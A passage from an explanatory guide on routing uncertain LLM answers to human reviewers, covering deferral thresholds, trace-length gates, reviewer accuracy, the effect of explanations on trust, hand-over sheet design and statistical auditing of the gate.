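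The external threshold failed when its labels came from a different task from the one it was used on. Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, and with a requirement of 75%, it scored worse than abstaining on every question.

Better calibration may not make models act on their confidence either. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models how likely various future events were, then had them bet on the same events at given odds. Most of the models bet correctly on a coin toss, so they understood the task. On real events, no model's bets agreed with its own confidence more than 79% of the time. The models could also use a search tool that the prompt described as reliable, but their use of it was only loosely related to their confidence. Across the experiments, a model's calibration was only weakly related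 to how consistently it acted (average correlation 0.17).

Relying on the judge to abstain is no safer. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports that the two model raters whose grades were closest to the physicians' never used the option to abstain, so a gate triggered by abstentions would have sent no cases to a physician. The judge should return a score for every case, and ordinary code should compare that score with the threshold. The organisation can then change the threshold in one place and see why the gate deferred a case.

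### A gate that uses only trace length

One simple and useful external rule is to defer the questions on which a reasoning model writes the most, as Zellinger and Thomson (2025) did in *Fail Fast, or Ask*. To defer 10% of cases, they set the threshold at the 90th percentile of output length. They tested three models on 500 competition mathematics questions of the highest difficulty level.

Qwen3 235B got 14 of the 500 questions wrong (2.8%). Deferring the 7.5% with the longest outputs cut its error rate on the rest from about 3% to 1%. About 38 reviews caught nine or ten of the 14 errors, while 38 random reviews would have caught about one. For DeepSeek-R1, deferring 20% of the questions cut the error rate from about 6% to 3%. The same rule did not lower the error rate of OpenAI's o3. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that OpenAI may have optimised the length of o3's reasoning in a way that weakens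 its link with question difficulty.

The Qwen3 result is impressive but imprecise, because with four or five errors among about 462 released answers, the true error rate could be as high as 2%. The researchers also tested each threshold on the same questions they used to set it. Still, trace length takes almost no computation, and in the SELFDOUBT tests it did almost as well as counting words of doubt, so it is worth trying before paying for a judge.

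They also tried sending every question first to a faster model without a reasoning trace, which could answer it, pass it to the reasoning model or send it to a person. When the faster model dealt with 60% of the questions, Qwen3's average response time fell by 38%, but average accuracy over deferral rates up to 20% fell from 99% to 93%. The time saved was smaller than expected because the questions left for the reasoning model were mostly the slow ones.

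### How accurate the reviewer is

Zellinger and Thomson assumed that the human expert is always right and answers instantly. In practice, a review helps only if the reviewer does better than the model on the cases the gate defers, and those are often hard for people too.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) studied how well people could tell whether an animal was present in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Individual volunteers had been right on 96.1% of ordinary photographs. When 198 other people judged 80 photographs on which an AI model was uncertain, they were right only 58.4% of the time if they saw no message about the model. These figures come from different groups of people, and the experimenters had chosen the 80 photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. But the difference is large enough to show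 that accuracy on routine work is a poor estimate of accuracy on deferred cases.

Reviewers' accuracy can determine whether deferral is worthwhile. Suppose the model is wrong on half of the deferred cases, an error costs £40 and a review costs £10. A reviewer who is wrong 4% of the time prevents £18.40 of expected losses per case. One who is wrong 42% of the time prevents only £3.20, which is less than the review costs. The builder should therefore measure reviewers' accuracy on a sample of deferred cases with known answers.

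Learning-to-defer methods train or adjust the gate to account for the reviewer's accuracy. Some also allow that accuracy to change during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models the reviewer's accuracy as depending on how much work they have already done, and limits their workload.

The message shown with a deferred case also affects reviewers' accuracy. Bondi and colleagues compared four options: no message, a notice that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, and both. Accuracy was highest with the notice alone, at 61.9%. The researchers suspect that people concentrated harder when they knew a photograph was difficult. Showing the prediction did more harm than good. On its own, it raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the model was right, but when the model was wrong, accuracy fell to 41.9%, compared with 50.6% under the other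 options.

Bondi and colleagues do not expect the same pattern on every task. Their gate deferred uncertain predictions, while a mismatch gate defers confident ones. A reviewer may be at least as likely to follow a confident wrong answer as an uncertain one.

### What explanations do to reviewers

An explanation can make a reviewer more trusting without making them more accurate. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Across three models, people's estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own token-based confidence. Longer explanations raised people's confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

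Most of these people had no expertise in the subject. When they disagreed with the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Sending such cases to non-experts would have made the results slightly worse. Explanations did not noticeably help the mathematics students tested by Zhu and colleagues either.

The format of the explanation may affect whether people accept an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high school graduates to judge answers to university entrance problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, in one of five formats. The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers.

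| What people saw with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that arguments for and against the answer were the only format that truly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People accepted the fewest wrong answers with this format, which matters most when reviewing flagged cases. But the summary moved both figures in the same direction by a smaller amount, and the full trace gave the same overall accuracy of 60.4%. With only 25 people per format, the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be due to chance. Two-sided arguments are therefore worth trying, but this result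 does not establish that they work.

Reviewers' preferences are a poor guide to which format to use. People rated the one-sided arguments helpful in 83% of cases, more than any other format, but they also accepted the most wrong answers when they saw these arguments.

People seem more cautious about a model's answer when its explanation visibly contradicts itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a model's responses. When the model was wrong, people agreed with it 83.3% of the time if its explanation was consistent and 69.7% if it contradicted itself. Only three of the explanations contained a contradiction, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even with a contradictory explanation, people usually accepted the wrong answer, which suggests that many did not notice the contradiction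 and that the hand-over should point it out.

When there was no explanation, adding links to sources lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. But 189 of the 308 people never opened a link, so it is better to show the reviewer the relevant passage directly.

### The hand-over sheet

These results suggest showing the reviewer the case in two stages. A pilot study in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) used this approach. Twenty biomedical researchers who did not specialize in spinal disorders read the 30 spinal scan reports on which a model was least certain. They first gave their own answer. If it differed from the model's, they saw the model's main reasons for and against the diagnosis and could change their answer. All 20 became more accurate, and whether they changed their answer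 depended on whether the model was right. The study had no group that learned only that the model disagreed, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look rather than from seeing the reasons.

The table applies the same idea to the contract question in which the model claimed the Act requires seven days' notice. It assumes the gate checked the claim against the text of the Act.

| Stage | What the sheet contains | In the notice example |
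|---|---|---|
| 1 | The case and its source material | The buyer gave ten days' written notice. Can the buyer recover the cost? The relevant section of the Act is attached. |
| 1 | The reason for the flag, without the answer | The model was confident, but its explanation failed a check. |
| 1 | The reviewer's own answer | No |
| 2 | The model's answer and the step that failed | Yes. The model stated a notice period of seven days. |
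| 2 | The evidence against that step | The Act requires at least 30 days. |
| 2 | The final decision, the type of fault and the time taken | No; false fact; three minutes |

In stage 1, the reviewer learns that the gate deferred the case, because this information helped in the wildlife study. They don't see the model's answer, which could mislead them, or the 95% confidence figure, which looked unreliable and so triggered the deferral. In stage 2, the sheet should present the failed step as something to check, not as an established error, because judges also flag sound steps. If the reviewer and the model still disagree, the sheet can add a short argument for each answer.

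Hiding the model's answer makes the review longer, but it makes sense when the reviewer can answer the case in a few minutes, as in the notice example. If a full answer would take hours, such as an analysis of a long contract, the sheet should start with the failed step and its source, and the reviewer should judge that step before reading the model's conclusion.

No study seems to have compared these choices for mismatches, so an organisation should test them on its own reviewers. It could hide the model's answer in a random half of the cases, then compare the reviewers' accuracy in the two halves on cases with known answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 90%, it would need about 200 such cases in each half.

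### Monitoring the gate

Reviewers never see the answers that the gate releases, so the organisation needs to audit a random sample of them. The auditors should answer each case before they see the model's answer, as reviewers do.

Small audits detect only large changes. If 5 of 100 audited answers are wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 2% to 11%, so one audit of that size isn't enough to distinguish a gate with a 5% error rate from one with 10%. It takes about 185 audited answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. An organisation that audits 50 answers a week would need about four weeks to reach that number, and would release errors at the higher rate in the meantime. If that is too slow, it should audit more answers or concentrate on the cases where an error would do the most harm.

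The share of mismatched cases gives a faster signal because it can be measured without knowing the right answers. If 10% of cases are normally mismatches and the gate handles 1,000 a week, the weekly figure will vary by chance between about 8% and 12% most of the time. A week at 15% means something has changed, perhaps the questions, the model or the judge. A sudden fall needs checking too, because more persuasive explanations can lower the share without correcting any answers. An audit of the high-confidence answers with a high Q can show whether this has happened.

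The organisation should also track how often reviewers overturn flagged answers. If 40% of flagged answers used to be wrong and reviewers now overturn only 15%, the flags may have become less useful, or the reviewers may have started to approve answers without checking. The organisation can tell which by slipping in a few cases with known errors, because attentive reviewers will still catch them.

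Too many deferrals can cause that kind of inattention. If reviewers can handle 200 cases a day and the gate sends 230, the backlog grows by 30 a day and reaches 300 cases, or a day and a half of work, after ten working days. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* counts waiting time as part of the cost of a review, so the best decision depends on queue length. In the cost example with a perfect reviewer, a delay that adds £5 to the £10 cost of a review raises the error probability needed to justify deferral from 25% to 37.5%. If tiredness raises a reviewer's error rate from 5% to 15%, the threshold rises from 30% to 40% even without a delay.

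The organisation has to decide in advance what happens when the review queue is full. If the software releases the extra answers unreviewed, the error probability needed to trigger a review rises on the busiest days without anyone deciding to raise it. It is safer to hold the riskiest cases and tell users that their answers will take longer, to raise the threshold for deferral only by a recorded decision, and then to audit more of the answers released under the new threshold.
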